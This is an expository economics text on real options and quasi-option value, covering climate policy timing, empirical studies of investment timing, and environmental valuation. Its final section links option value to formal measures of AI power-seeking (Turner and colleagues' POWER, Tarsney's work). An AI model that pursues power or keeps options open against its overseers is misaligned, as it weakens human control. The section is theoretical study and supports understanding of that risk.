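Cutting emissions and waiting can both have irreversible consequences. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls these sunk costs and sunk benefits. A power company that installs scrubbers or scraps its old machines can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. But cutting emissions now avoids damage that nobody could repair later. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both irreversibilities, so it can be biased for or against acting now.

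A small example shows how to weigh one against the other. Cutting emissions, which economists call abatement, costs 1. Without it, damage will be 0 or 4 with equal chance. If the government waits, it learns which, but a share f of any damage is already locked in. It can still prevent the rest at the same cost of 1. Acting now costs 1. Waiting costs nothing if there is no damage and 4f + 1 if there is, so its expected cost is

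(1 + 4f)/2.

Waiting is better if f is below 0.25, and acting now is better if f is above it.

| Share of damage locked in by waiting | Cost of waiting, with news | Cost of waiting, no news | Gain from the news | Better choice, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Act now |
| 75% or more | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | Act now |

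The gain from the news, 0.5, is the quasi-option value: half the time, the news saves the government from spending 1 unnecessarily. Waiting is worthwhile only if this gain exceeds the expected damage that waiting locks in, which is 2f. In the row for 50 per cent, the news is still worth 0.5, but waiting locks in expected damage of 1, so the government should act now. Above 75 per cent, preventing the remaining damage would cost more than the damage itself, so a government that waits has in effect decided never to act.

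Suppose the government can recover part of its spending if abatement proves unnecessary, for instance by selling the equipment. If a share k is unrecoverable, acting now has an expected cost of (1 + k)/2 and is better than waiting when 4f is greater than k. Because the odds are even, the government only needs to compare the irreversible damage from waiting with the unrecoverable spending from acting now. If it can recover half the money, it should act now if f exceeds 0.125.

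When abatement is easily reversed, the prospect of learning can even be a reason to act sooner. Suppose the damage is either 0 or only 1.5, and the government can recover all its spending. If no news is coming, it should never abate, because the expected damage of 0.75 is less than the cost. But if news is coming, it should abate now, because that costs 0.5 on average and waiting costs more for any f above zero.

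### What the climate models found

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies this tension between emitting too much and investing too much in pollution control. In an earlier three-period version, as Pindyck describes it, the pollutant never decays and people learn about its harm between the first two periods. Faster learning lowers first-period emissions if abatement costs are not sunk, but can raise or lower them if those costs are at least partly sunk.

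Epstein's condition doesn't resolve the matter, because even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet it in either direction. Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed this in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* and derived a different condition under which the irreversibility effect holds.

A two-period model shows how this can happen. Suppose emissions of e in a period bring a benefit of 2e − ½e², and damage is ½θ times the square of total emissions, where θ is the unknown severity. First-period emissions are 1, and the planner then chooses second-period emissions, which can't be negative. The last two columns show the expected harm from slightly higher first-period emissions.

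| Severity θ (equal chance) | Extra harm, no news | Extra harm, news coming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 or 5 | 3.0 | 3.25 |

In the mild case, the planner can respond to any news by adjusting later emissions, which reduces the harm from emitting more today, so learning is a reason to emit more. In the severe case, bad news would make the planner want to take gas back out of the air, which the model forbids, so learning is a reason to emit less. The climate result therefore depends on how likely people are ever to want negative emissions, which Gollier and colleagues thought rather unlikely.

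This helps to explain the early numerical results. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), also by Kolstad, used a model of economic growth with an uncertain climate. It found no significant effect from the accumulation of greenhouse gases and a small effect from sunk abatement costs. Gollier and colleagues suggest that learning may also have weak effects in such models because many of them assume a relative risk aversion of exactly 1, at which learning makes no difference unless the irreversibility matters. Gollier and colleagues also dispute Kolstad's claim to have separated risk aversion from the irreversibility effect, since the direction of the effect in their model depends on the utility function.

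Pindyck treats policy as a single large investment. A pollutant builds up and slowly decays, while the yearly harm from each ton fluctuates like the project's value in the investment model. Society can pay a sunk cost to end emissions permanently. In the main example, emissions are 300,000 tons a year, ending them costs $2 billion, the interest rate is 4 per cent, and 2 per cent of the stock decays each year. Each ton in the stock currently does $20 of harm a year, and that figure has a volatility of 20 per cent.

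Under the ordinary rule, society should adopt the policy once the harm exceeds $16 a ton. The policy already passes this test, with an NPV of $0.5 billion. But the option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, so society should wait until the harm reaches $32 a ton, or about $60 if volatility is 40 per cent. If the pollutant never decayed, each ton would do harm for longer, so the ordinary threshold would fall to about $11. The threshold that accounts for the value of waiting would fall to about $21, still roughly twice as high.

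More uncertainty leads to a longer delay in all of Pindyck's models, including one where emissions fall gradually and one where the stock of pollutant fluctuates at random. This is because adopting the policy commits society to lower emissions permanently, while waiting a month allows only one more month of emissions. The conclusion depends on the assumption that every abatement cost is sunk, which Pindyck concedes may be extreme. A carbon tax that a later government could repeal would be a smaller commitment.

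*Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, a 2003 article by Anthony Fisher and Urvashi Narain, compares the two irreversibilities in a two-period model. Sunk abatement capital lowers the optimal early investment in abatement and the persistence of greenhouse gases raises it, but sunk capital has the stronger effect. Together with Kolstad's results, this suggests that sunk capital matters more, at least while later emission cuts can make up for earlier emissions. The evidence is weaker for changes that no later cut could reverse.

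### Tipping points

Lakes are a well-studied case of such changes. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes lakes in which sewage feeds algae. Even if a town stops the sewage, the algae persist for years because dead algae sink and release their nutrients again. Lake trout may never return if another fish has taken their place.

Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if a government that does not control pollution during it would never find control worthwhile later, whatever it learned. New information after a critical period has value only to a government that controlled pollution, because that government can relax the controls. The prospect of learning therefore strengthens the case for control, provided that control is reversible. If the whole cost of a treatment plant is sunk and running it is free, new information has no value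 after either choice.

The result also weakens if the damage becomes irreversible only after a lag. The government then has some time to learn and still act, so the prospect of new information may favour either acting now or waiting. The same is true of many kinds of temporary damage. Fisher and Hanemann expect that new information will usually be worth more to a government that has controlled pollution, but they present this as an intuition to test case by case.

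Suppose the abatement example includes a tipping point. If the damage is real, waiting has a chance h of crossing a threshold beyond which abatement is useless, and otherwise locks in no damage. The expected cost of waiting is then (1 + 3h)/2, so the government should act now if h is above one in three. A smaller chance is enough to justify acting now when the possible loss is larger compared with the cost of prevention. If the possible damage is 40 instead of 4, the government should act now if h is above about 2.6 per cent.

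Some models represent a catastrophe as a sudden event whose yearly probability depends on the stock of greenhouse gas. Pindyck says this kind of risk has a very limited effect in an early model by Narain and Fisher, because it only raises the effective discount rate. That is true if nobody can change the risk. But if lower emissions make the catastrophe less likely, reducing them has an additional benefit. In their 2003 article, Fisher and Narain find that such a risk increases the optimal amount of early investment, regardless of how sunk the capital is or how long the gas stays in the atmosphere.

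Most of these models also assume that news arrives on its own, but *Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018) assumes that people learn how harmful warming is from the warming itself. The best carbon price should then grow faster than the economy while past warming is too slight to reveal the long-run harm, and more slowly once warming starts to reveal it. A government that waits for this evidence has to accept the warming that produces it.

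Cutting emissions can also help reveal what causes warming. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* argues that this gives even people who doubt that emissions cause warming a reason to reduce them. A rise in emissions would also be informative, but it would be irreversible.

Newer models can track changing beliefs over many periods, but they have too many variables for older numerical methods to handle. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) teaches neural-network methods for solving such models, including models with learning about climate sensitivity, the warming that doubling carbon dioxide would cause.

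### Questions to ask before waiting

1. **What does delay destroy?** The losses that count are those that later action could not make good at a price worth paying. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of a steel mill on a lake shore, which an owner could physically convert into a bowling alley but might never find it worthwhile to convert. Conversely, the loss of a species that people hardly value may not change the best policy. The government should make the same list for acting now, including any equipment it could not resell.

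2. **How fast does delay destroy it?** If each year of waiting in the abatement example locks in another 2 per cent of the damage, the government can afford to wait 12.5 years for a definite answer. If it locks in 10 per cent, the limit is two and a half years. A steady rate is a poor guide where there may be a tipping point.

3. **Does learning come sooner?** At 2 per cent a year, a study that takes ten years is worth waiting for and one that takes fifteen is not. If the study has only an even chance of settling the question, the limit falls from 12.5 years to just over six. Research funding can also shorten the wait. Finishing a definitive study in five years instead of ten would cut the expected cost of waiting from 0.9 to 0.7, so the government should be willing to pay up to a fifth of the cost of abatement for the faster answer.

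## Judging whether people, firms and governments value waiting correctly

The models described so far give the best time to commit. Checking whether people commit at that time is difficult, because a researcher can usually see when a firm invested but not what the firm expected then.

### Two tests

In one test, a researcher calculates the threshold value at which a firm should invest in a project, then compares it with the project's value when the firm did invest. If a gas well has a threshold of $7.5 million, a firm that drills at $6 million has moved too early, and a firm still waiting at $9 million has waited too long. Calculating the threshold requires a figure for every input, including the volatility the firm expected. If the researcher gets one of these wrong, the result looks just like a mistake by the firm.

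The other test is whether investment falls when uncertainty rises and nothing else changes. It needs fewer figures, and under the ordinary NPV rule investment would not fall if expected cash flows and the discount rate stayed the same. But other things usually change too. Prices often become volatile when demand collapses, and the collapse alone would reduce investment. Banks may lend less in a volatile market. Risk-averse owners may dislike a volatile project even if they can't postpone it. Rivals also affect timing, since a firm will hurry if it fears a competitor and hold back if it hopes to learn from one.

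Even a clean result from this second test shows only that firms respond to volatility in the right direction. A firm could wait longer whenever volatility rises and still invest too early every time.

### Oil and gas wells

Drilling suits both tests. A firm can't recover the cost of a well, futures markets provide a price for the oil, and the prices of options on those futures show how much volatility traders expect. The decision to drill also matters for supply because, as Kellogg (2014) explains in *How Oil-Price Shocks Affect Producers and Consumers*, output from existing Texas wells hardly responds to the oil price, while the drilling of new wells responds strongly.

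Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, found that Texas firms drilled less when traders expected the oil price to be volatile, after allowing for the level of the price. In a fitted model of when a firm should drill, the optimal response to volatility was about as large as the firms' actual response, and ignoring volatility would have lost a firm a significant amount of money. Volatility implied by option prices explained drilling better than volatility measured from past prices, so the firms seem to have looked ahead. Kellogg studied only fields with a single operator, so the comparison excludes competition between rivals in the same field.

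Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, used weekly counts of US oil rigs since 2012, when fracking was already widespread, and also found that uncertainty about the oil price reduces drilling. Copper mining seems different, since greater uncertainty has encouraged investment at many mines. This may be because a mine takes years to build. A firm that waits for a high price before building may miss it, while a firm that has already built can leave the mine shut if the price is low.

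In *Real Option Exercise* (2019), Décaire, Gilje and Taillard applied both tests to natural gas drilling in Oklahoma. A firm with one producing well on a square mile of land keeps the right to drill more there for as long as that well produces, which can be 20 to 40 years. Between 2005 and 2016, 159 firms held 2,853 such rights and used 680 of them. Each well cost about $4.7 million.

An increase of one standard deviation in expected volatility made a firm 14 per cent less likely to drill in a given month, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the gas price made it 26 per cent more likely. Drilling by other firms on adjacent land had an effect of similar size, raising the likelihood by 11 to 38 per cent. Firms reacted most to experienced neighbours, whose public filings show how deep they drilled and which fracking methods they used.

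Neighbours also share the same rock, so they might drill at the same time without learning anything from each other. To rule this out, Décaire and colleagues looked at how each neighbouring site ranked among its owner's other projects. Firms have limited money and crews, so they drill a site of given quality sooner when they have nothing better to drill elsewhere. That ranking should not depend on the land next door, but it helped predict when the firm next door would drill. In these estimates the effect of volatility was about the same size as before but no longer statistically significant, so the evidence on volatility is weaker here than in Texas.

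For the other test, Décaire and colleagues calculated a threshold for every well. On average, firms drilled when the gas was worth $6.66 million, below the threshold of $7.08 million. The researchers call the $0.42 million difference the forgone value, and it stayed positive when they varied the discount rate, taxes and royalties.

But the firms lost little by not waiting. Drilling at the average value brought in $1.92 million after costs, and by the threshold formula, the option to wait until the value reached $7.08 million was worth about $1.94 million. The loss on such a well is only about $25,000 because the delay offsets nearly all of the extra gain. The loss grows quickly for wells drilled further below their thresholds, and would be roughly $100,000 at twice the shortfall.

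Some of the apparent mistakes also came from information that the first calculation left out. Where neighbours had drilled, new wells produced about 14 per cent more gas than predicted from the first well on the land. Adjusting for this reduced the share of wells with active neighbours that seemed to have been drilled too early from 57 to 44 per cent. Even if firms drilled exactly on time, about half the wells would seem early if the researchers' estimates were too high as often as too low. So this test doesn't show that the firms were systematically impatient.

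### Gold mines

Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. The price of gold fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, and the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 per cent. When the price recovered, few of the closed mines reopened. Over the decade, Moel and Tufano counted 86 economic closures and 10 economic reopenings. They estimated that a typical mine had a 91.5 per cent chance of being open if it had been open the year before, and a 16 per cent chance if it had been closed.

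The theory of hysteresis predicts this persistence, but so do other explanations. Some mines reported as closed may really have been abandoned, since American owners who admit to abandoning a mine apparently have to clean up the site. Moel and Tufano removed 46 mines that had produced no gold for at least two years, and the pattern remained. They also concede that any reluctance to close, including a manager's pride, can enter the model as a "closing cost". With closing costs defined that broadly, persistence could hardly be evidence against the model.

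Volatility gives a better test, because a manager who recalculated NPV every year would ignore it. A one-standard-deviation increase in volatility raised the chance that an open mine would stay open from 91.5 to 94 per cent. It had no statistically significant effect on closed mines, but ten reopenings are too few to rule one out. All the mines sold the same metal, so the study covers only one ten-year history of volatility.

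Whether a company closed a mine also depended on how profitable its other mines and businesses were. Their profitability shouldn't matter if each mine closes at its own best time. Moel and Tufano suspect that the link reflects how companies divide money among their operations. The finding is evidence that companies didn't time closures perfectly, but it doesn't show whether they closed mines too early or too late.

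### What people do in experiments

In a laboratory the experimenter sets the odds, so researchers don't have to guess what the investors expected. List and Haigh (2010), in *Investment under Uncertainty: Testing the Options Model with Professional Traders*, tested the bad news principle on students and on traders at the Chicago Board of Trade. One of their contracts cost 10 units and paid 3 immediately, plus either 12 or 1 depending on the colour of a ball drawn later. Subjects could buy before the draw, or give up the 3 and decide after seeing the ball. The two colours were equally likely, so buying early was better only if the bad payoff was above 4, no matter how large the good one was.

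For two contracts, the ordinary NPV rule favoured buying early, but waiting was worth more. Only about 20 per cent of students bought those contracts early. Changing the good payoff had no significant effect on their choices, while lowering the bad payoff made them more likely to wait.

Loss-averse people, who mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, would behave in much the same way even if they had no idea what waiting was worth. To address this, List and Haigh tested traders, because earlier studies had found little loss aversion among market professionals. The traders also responded to the bad payoff and ignored the good one. List and Haigh then ran a version with 75 more students in which every payoff was a loss. The option model still predicted many of the choices, though there were hints of loss aversion. The stakes were tiny, with a unit worth one cent to a student and four cents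 to a trader.

List and Haigh's subjects only had to compare two alternatives, which is easier than finding a threshold. In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) showed subjects a project whose value moved at random and let them invest at any moment by paying a fixed cost. The opportunity could expire without warning, which gave subjects a reason not to wait forever. The experimenters set the odds so that the best threshold was a small, medium or large margin above the cost. In the group with the largest margin, subjects should have waited until the project was worth 1.8 times its cost.

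Subjects with the small margin invested close to the best threshold on average. The others invested too early, although those with higher best thresholds did wait for higher values. In the working paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, the 69 subjects played 80 rounds each, and by the last 20 rounds the values at which they invested were approaching the best thresholds. They still responded too little to differences in volatility and in the risk that the opportunity would expire.

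Subjects seem to have improved by reacting to their own mistakes. They adjusted after an early investment cost them money and after an opportunity expired while they waited. On average they reacted more strongly to missed opportunities, but that reaction varied more from person to person. In simulations, this simple way of learning leads to nearly optimal thresholds without any calculation of option value.

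Eighty rounds with immediate feedback is more practice than most managers ever get with one kind of investment. A company that drills hundreds of wells may come close, which could help explain Kellogg's results, but a government that dams one valley gets no comparable practice.

In an experiment by Abdullah Yavas and C. F. Sirmans, 114 students also invested too early. But in another experiment, subjects deciding when to choose a risky technology tended to wait too long. So people don't always act too early, and the direction of their mistake probably depends on what they are waiting for and how they receive the news.

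### Why firms seldom calculate option value

Some firms behave roughly as the theory predicts, but few use its formulas. Posen, Leiblein and Chen (2014), in *Real Real Options*, reject the explanation that managers don't understand flexibility, arguing that good managers understand it well enough without the mathematics. They also argue that conventional theory greatly overstates the value firms can get from flexibility. The theory assumes that managers will learn precisely what a project is worth and then act correctly on that knowledge. In practice the information is often noisy, and managers may misread it.

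In the two-date project that pays 0 or 4, with β = 0.9, waiting for reliable news was worth 1.35, compared with 1 for acting immediately. If the manager follows news that is wrong a fifth of the time, waiting is worth only 0.99, slightly less than acting immediately. The manager will sometimes drop a good project and sometimes start a bad one, and the same discount for delay still applies.

On this account, a firm that invests "too early" by the standard formula may be sensibly allowing for its own errors, which makes it harder to call firms irrational based on threshold tests. But this doesn't show that their timing is right, and Posen and colleagues rely on a computer model and anecdotal evidence about managers, not data from firms.

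### When a rival may get there first

The chance that a rival will take an opportunity lowers the threshold in the same way as the risk of a project suddenly becoming worthless does in McDonald and Siegel's model. In the example with 20 per cent volatility, a 4 per cent yearly chance lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.6 times the cost, and a 20 per cent yearly chance lowers it to 1.33 times.

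Real rivals also anticipate each other's moves. If each expects the other to invest at 1.6, each has a reason to invest slightly sooner, and the threshold falls further. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, worked out where the threshold stops falling when the first investor takes everything and each investor knows only their own cost. The best threshold is always below a lone investor's, and someone with the highest possible cost should invest as soon as the value covers that cost.

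They tested this on 72 students, with costs drawn at random between 50 and 80. A student with a cost of 50 and no rivals should have waited for a value of 75 or 90, depending on how the value moved. With two rivals, a student with the same cost should have waited for a value of no more than 60.

| | Median value at investment, first set of odds | Median value at investment, second set of odds |
|---|---|---|
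| Alone | about 80 | about 87 |
| With two rivals | 66–67 | 66–67 |

The odds affected lone investors but made no significant difference to those with rivals, as the theory predicts. Lone investors invested much too early, since their best thresholds would have averaged about 98 and 117. Students with rivals came much closer to the best strategy because it required less waiting, not because they had learned to wait better.

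The investor with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time, so the project usually went to the right person despite the rush. Many students seem to have added a fixed margin to their cost instead of adjusting it as the theory requires, but in simulations this reduced their earnings by less than a cent a round. The experiment is an extreme case, because the first firm into a real market seldom takes all of it.

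In 2002 Steven Grenadier studied the more common case, in which several firms share a market and each can add capacity at any time. Every addition lowers the price for all of them. If there are n identical firms and a 1 per cent rise in price reduces sales by ε per cent, the firms expand when the NPV of new capacity reaches 1/(nε − 1) times its cost. The table uses ε = 1.5.

| Number of firms | NPV of new capacity when firms build it, as a share of cost |
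|---|---|
| 1 | 200% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 7% |

With many firms, the required NPV is close to zero, so the ordinary rule of investing when NPV is positive seems to be right again. Part of the 200 per cent for a single firm comes from monopoly power, because a monopolist holds back capacity to keep the price high.

John Leahy had shown in 1993 that the price at which a competitive firm should enter is nevertheless the same as if it had no competitors. When the price gets high enough, other firms enter and stop it from rising further. Their entry works like the price ceiling in Maoz's model, so it doesn't change when the firm should enter.

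In the example with 20 per cent volatility, a firm that ignored its competitors would build when a plant seemed to be worth twice its cost. Because new entrants will hold the price down, the plant is actually worth only its cost at that point. A firm that enters then breaks even on average, and one that enters sooner loses money. Grenadier's and Leahy's results therefore agree. Competition removes the profit from waiting, but firms should still wait until the price is well above the level that would cover their costs if it were certain to last.

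This complicates the threshold test. Firms in a competitive industry that invest at an NPV of zero may be timing their investments perfectly. A researcher who ignores future entry will overestimate what their plants are worth and may conclude that the same firms waited too long.

Rivals can also be a reason to wait, because a firm can learn from what they do. In most industries this effect is hard to separate from the advantage of moving first. The gas study and *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* both use extra wells on land that firms already controlled, because one firm's drilling there affects the value of its neighbour's gas almost entirely by revealing information about it.

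### Estimates for forests, species and lakes

Governments are harder to test than firms because they make few decisions of the same kind, and there are no futures prices for things like undiscovered species. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the size of quasi-option value (QOV) rather than whether officials act on it.

The published estimates are few and depend heavily on assumptions. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), which found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified conserving more of it. But QOV mattered much less than the more familiar questions of how much to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how fast forest would gain value as it became scarcer. In the Thai park study, QOV was also a very small share of the land's value, but it was enough to change the plan for one plot.

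Fisher and Hanemann's quasi-option value estimate of $0.328 billion for the wild relative of corn depends mostly on their guess that preserving its habitat has a one-in-four chance of yielding any benefit. With their other assumptions unchanged, a one-in-eight chance would reduce the estimate to about $0.18 billion, and an even chance would raise it to about $0.62 billion. They also had no direct evidence for the benefits of developing the land, and assumed a maximum of $7 billion to match the scale of the benefits from preservation. Their example shows how to do the calculation but is not evidence of what the habitat was worth.

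Surveys instead ask people what they would pay. Jinhua Zhao and Catherine Kling point out that someone who agrees to pay for an environmental improvement today gives up the chance to learn first whether it is worth the money. They call this loss the commitment cost, and it should reduce what the person will pay now. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) estimated this cost using a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa that let people commit now or wait a year and learn more. The commitment cost came to more than 75 per cent of the average amount people were willing to pay.

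The survey had only 158 respondents, and some may have preferred to wait for other reasons, such as having more money next year. In a survey about a coastal wetland in Sardinia, Strazzera and colleagues (2010) told residents that scientists could still learn more about the site's value. Residents were then willing to pay more for plans that avoided irreversible changes in the meantime.

The 75 per cent for Clear Lake is a share of what people would pay for one improvement, so it doesn't contradict the 1.6 per cent for the Thai forest, which is a share of the land's total value. The surveys suggest that ordinary people value the chance to learn before committing, at least when a questionnaire draws their attention to it. They can't show that people value it correctly, because nobody knows what the respondents would have learned.

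### What official guidance asks for

The OECD chapter advises analysts to base irreversible decisions on as much information as they can feasibly get, and to be open about what they don't know. Analysts should compare acting now with waiting and then choosing, and recommend delay only if more information could resolve the uncertainty. The chapter doesn't set a standard figure for quasi-option value, and it treats its size as less important than whether the chance to wait changes the decision.

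The US government gave similar advice in Circular A-4, its 2003 instructions to federal agencies on analysing regulations. It told agencies to consider doing more research before issuing a rule if uncertainty could change the conclusion, especially where the rule would require large or irreversible investments. It mentioned real options as a way to value the delay.

It is unclear how often agencies follow such advice. The OECD chapter found only a few studies that estimated QOV for environmental decisions, so the calculation is probably rare in ordinary appraisals. But officials could follow the advice without calculating QOV, for example by postponing a dam until biologists have surveyed the valley. To find out, a researcher would have to read the appraisals and check whether officials included "decide later" among the options they compared.

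## Comparing option value with measures of what an agent can reach

To estimate quasi-option value (QOV), an analyst needs a probability and a payoff for every outcome that matters. For an undiscovered species or an untested technology, these are often guesses. An analyst can more easily list what a decision leaves possible. For example, a valley that has not been flooded can still become a park, farms or a reservoir. Economists and artificial intelligence researchers have built measures of flexibility on this idea. Such a measure ranks positions in the same order as QOV under some conditions but can reverse the order under others.

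### Flexibility as what one can reach, and at what cost

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, used flexibility to explain why people hold liquid assets and delay irreversible investments. Graham-Tomasi gives their definition formally. The payoff has two parts, what a position yields and the cost of switching to another. Let G(x, k, θ) be the set of positions that someone at x can switch to for a cost of at most k in circumstances θ. Position x is more flexible than x′ if

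G(x, k, θ) contains G(x′, k, θ) for every k and θ.

Suppose a saver can hold cash or a deposit that pays 3 in interest. Withdrawing the deposit early forfeits the interest and incurs a fee of 4. The saver can use the deposit to buy anything that cash can buy, but only at this extra cost, so cash is the more flexible position. Next period the saver can enter a venture that will gain or lose 10, with equal probability. The table gives the saver's expected gain, ignoring discounting.

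| Position | No news about the venture | News before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 0 | 5 |
| Deposit | 3 | 4.5 |

If no news is coming, the saver should avoid the venture and take the deposit. If news is certain to come, the saver should hold cash, because learning is worth 5 to someone holding cash and only 1.5 to someone with a deposit. If the news is uncertain to arrive, cash is the better choice only when the chance of its arriving is above 86 per cent. Jones and Ostroy also relate the value of flexibility, more generally, to the amount of information a person expects to receive.

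They prefer the term "variability of beliefs", because the effect of news also depends on how unsure a person is to begin with. Suppose a survey gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks the venture has a 50 per cent chance of success will move to 80 or 20 per cent after reading it. Someone who starts at 95 per cent will move to 99 or 83 per cent and will invest either way, so flexibility has no learning value for that person.

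### When one set contains the other

If a person at x can reach everything that a person at x′ can reach, on the same terms, then the best result from x is at least as good as the best result from x′. This is true for every reward function, so it is also true on average over any collection of them. The comparison covers only what happens after the switch, so in the saver's case, the deposit's interest can still outweigh the flexibility of cash.

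*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) applies the same reasoning to agents whose outcomes depend on chance as well as their own choices. It compares sets of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent can produce through its available plans. Free information can enlarge this set but never shrink it, because the agent can ignore the information.

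In the dam example, officials who wait a year without a survey have two plans. At a discount factor β of 0.9, building is worth $22.5 million and not building is worth nothing. A survey adds two more plans, to build only if the wildlife is worthless ($45 million) and to build only if it is valuable (minus $22.5 million). The survey doubles the number of plans, but only the first new plan is useful. The QOV is $22.5 million, the difference between the best of the four plans and the best of the original two.

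The argument that a larger set is never worth less depends on the extra options costing nothing to keep and on whoever chooses later choosing well. In the widget factory example, waiting is worth 273 to a firm that would build even after bad news. A rule against building at the low price would remove that option and raise the value of waiting to 386.

Inclusion does not rank two sets if each contains an outcome the other lacks. Someone who wants only an outcome found in one set will prefer that set, however few outcomes it has. Jones and Ostroy's definition leaves further pairs unranked because it requires one set to contain the other at every cost level. A plot near a city might convert cheaply to three uses, while a remote plot might convert to those three and seven others, all at great expense. The definition does not rank these plots because the first offers more uses on a low budget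 but fewer on a high one.

Tarsney notes that most real choices involve such trade-offs, and proves that no ranking, however sophisticated, can fully solve the problem. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

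| What the agent likes | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| One of the ten outcomes | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. We can't say which position an unknown agent is more likely to prefer without knowing which kind is more common.

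### The definition of POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, obtain a complete ranking by specifying how likely each goal is. Their model has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions determine, with certainty or with some probability, which state comes next. R(s) is the reward in state s under the reward function R, and D is a probability distribution over such functions. V\*(s, R) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent with reward function R can get starting from state s. They define

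POWER(s) = [(1 − β)/β] × E[V\*(s, R) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. POWER therefore depends on D and β as well as on the state. (Turner and colleagues write γ for the discount factor.)

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and cannot control that reward. One unit in every period from the next one onwards is worth β/(1 − β) today, so multiplying by (1 − β)/β converts a total into an amount per period. POWER is thus the best reward per period that the agent can get from the next period on, averaged over the goals it might have.

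Turner and colleagues work out three cases in which each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The table gives their results at β = 0.9.

| What the agent can do from the state | POWER |
|---|---|
| Stay there forever, with no alternative | 0.500 |
| Stay, or visit a neighbouring state that sends it straight back | 0.588 |
| Stay, or move to a neighbouring state and remain there | 0.667 |

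One draw from this distribution averages 1/2, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. In the second case, an agent that prefers the neighbouring state can be there only every other period, so POWER falls between these two averages. An agent can reach the same number of states in the second and third cases, so counting reachable states would not distinguish them. In the third case, the agent could also alternate between the two states, but this does not raise POWER because alternating is never better than staying in the better state.

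POWER changes little across moves that are easy to reverse. If an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − β) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. If POWER falls by more than this in a single step, the agent cannot be sure of getting back in one step, although it might still return by a longer route.

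The choice of D can change the ranking. If D contains only a reward function that gives 1 for the dead end and 0 for everything else, the dead end has the highest POWER.

### Deriving the link to quasi-option value

POWER and QOV both involve an average of the best attainable values. The following derivation connects them by applying Traeger's definition of QOV to Turner and colleagues' model.

A plan that starts from state s determines how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. Let f be the list of these discounted visits. The value of the plan is f·R, the sum over all states of visits times reward. The best plan for a known reward function is therefore worth

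V\*(s, R) = max f·R,

where the maximum is over all the plans available from s.

Now suppose the agent in state s does not know its reward function. It believes that R comes from the distribution D, and it will learn R before it next acts. It can then choose the best plan for whatever R turns out to be, so its expected value is

Vˡ(s) = E[max f·R].

If it will never learn R, it must choose one plan for all the possibilities. The average value of a plan is f·R̄, where R̄ is the average reward function, which gives each state its expected reward. The best single plan is worth

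Vᵖ(s) = max f·R̄ = V\*(s, R̄).

The QOV of being in state s is Vˡ(s) − Vᵖ(s). The expected reward from the current state, R̄(s), is part of both values and cancels. Multiplying by (1 − β)/β to get an amount per period gives

QOV per period = POWER(s) − [(1 − β)/β] × [V\*(s, R̄) − R̄(s)].

The term after the minus sign is the best reward per period the agent can get from the next period on under the average reward function. QOV is therefore the same average as in POWER minus what the agent could have achieved without learning.

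If every state has the same expected reward, m, every plan yields m per period on average. The subtracted term is then m for every state, so POWER and QOV rank states in the same order. In the three cases above, m is 0.5, so the QOV per period is 0, 0.088 and 0.167. Multiplying by β/(1 − β), which is 9, gives totals of 0, 0.79 and 1.5.

The derivation requires the agent to learn its whole reward function before its next choice, whatever state it is in. If the agent learns the function later, or learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, POWER overstates what the agent can achieve.

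### What happens when expected rewards differ

Equal expected rewards are a strong assumption, because people usually have some idea which outcomes are better. The next table shows what can happen without this assumption. In each row, the agent moves in one step to an end state of its choice and stays there. An "uncertain" end state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

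| End states the agent can reach | POWER | Best under the average reward | QOV per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One uncertain | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two uncertain | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| One certain to pay 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Two uncertain and one certain to pay 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.9 | 0.010 |

The third position has more POWER than the second but no QOV. Adding an option with a certain value of 0.9 to the second position raises its POWER from 0.667 to 0.910 but cuts its QOV from 0.167 to 0.010. The new option is so good that news about the others will seldom change the agent's choice.

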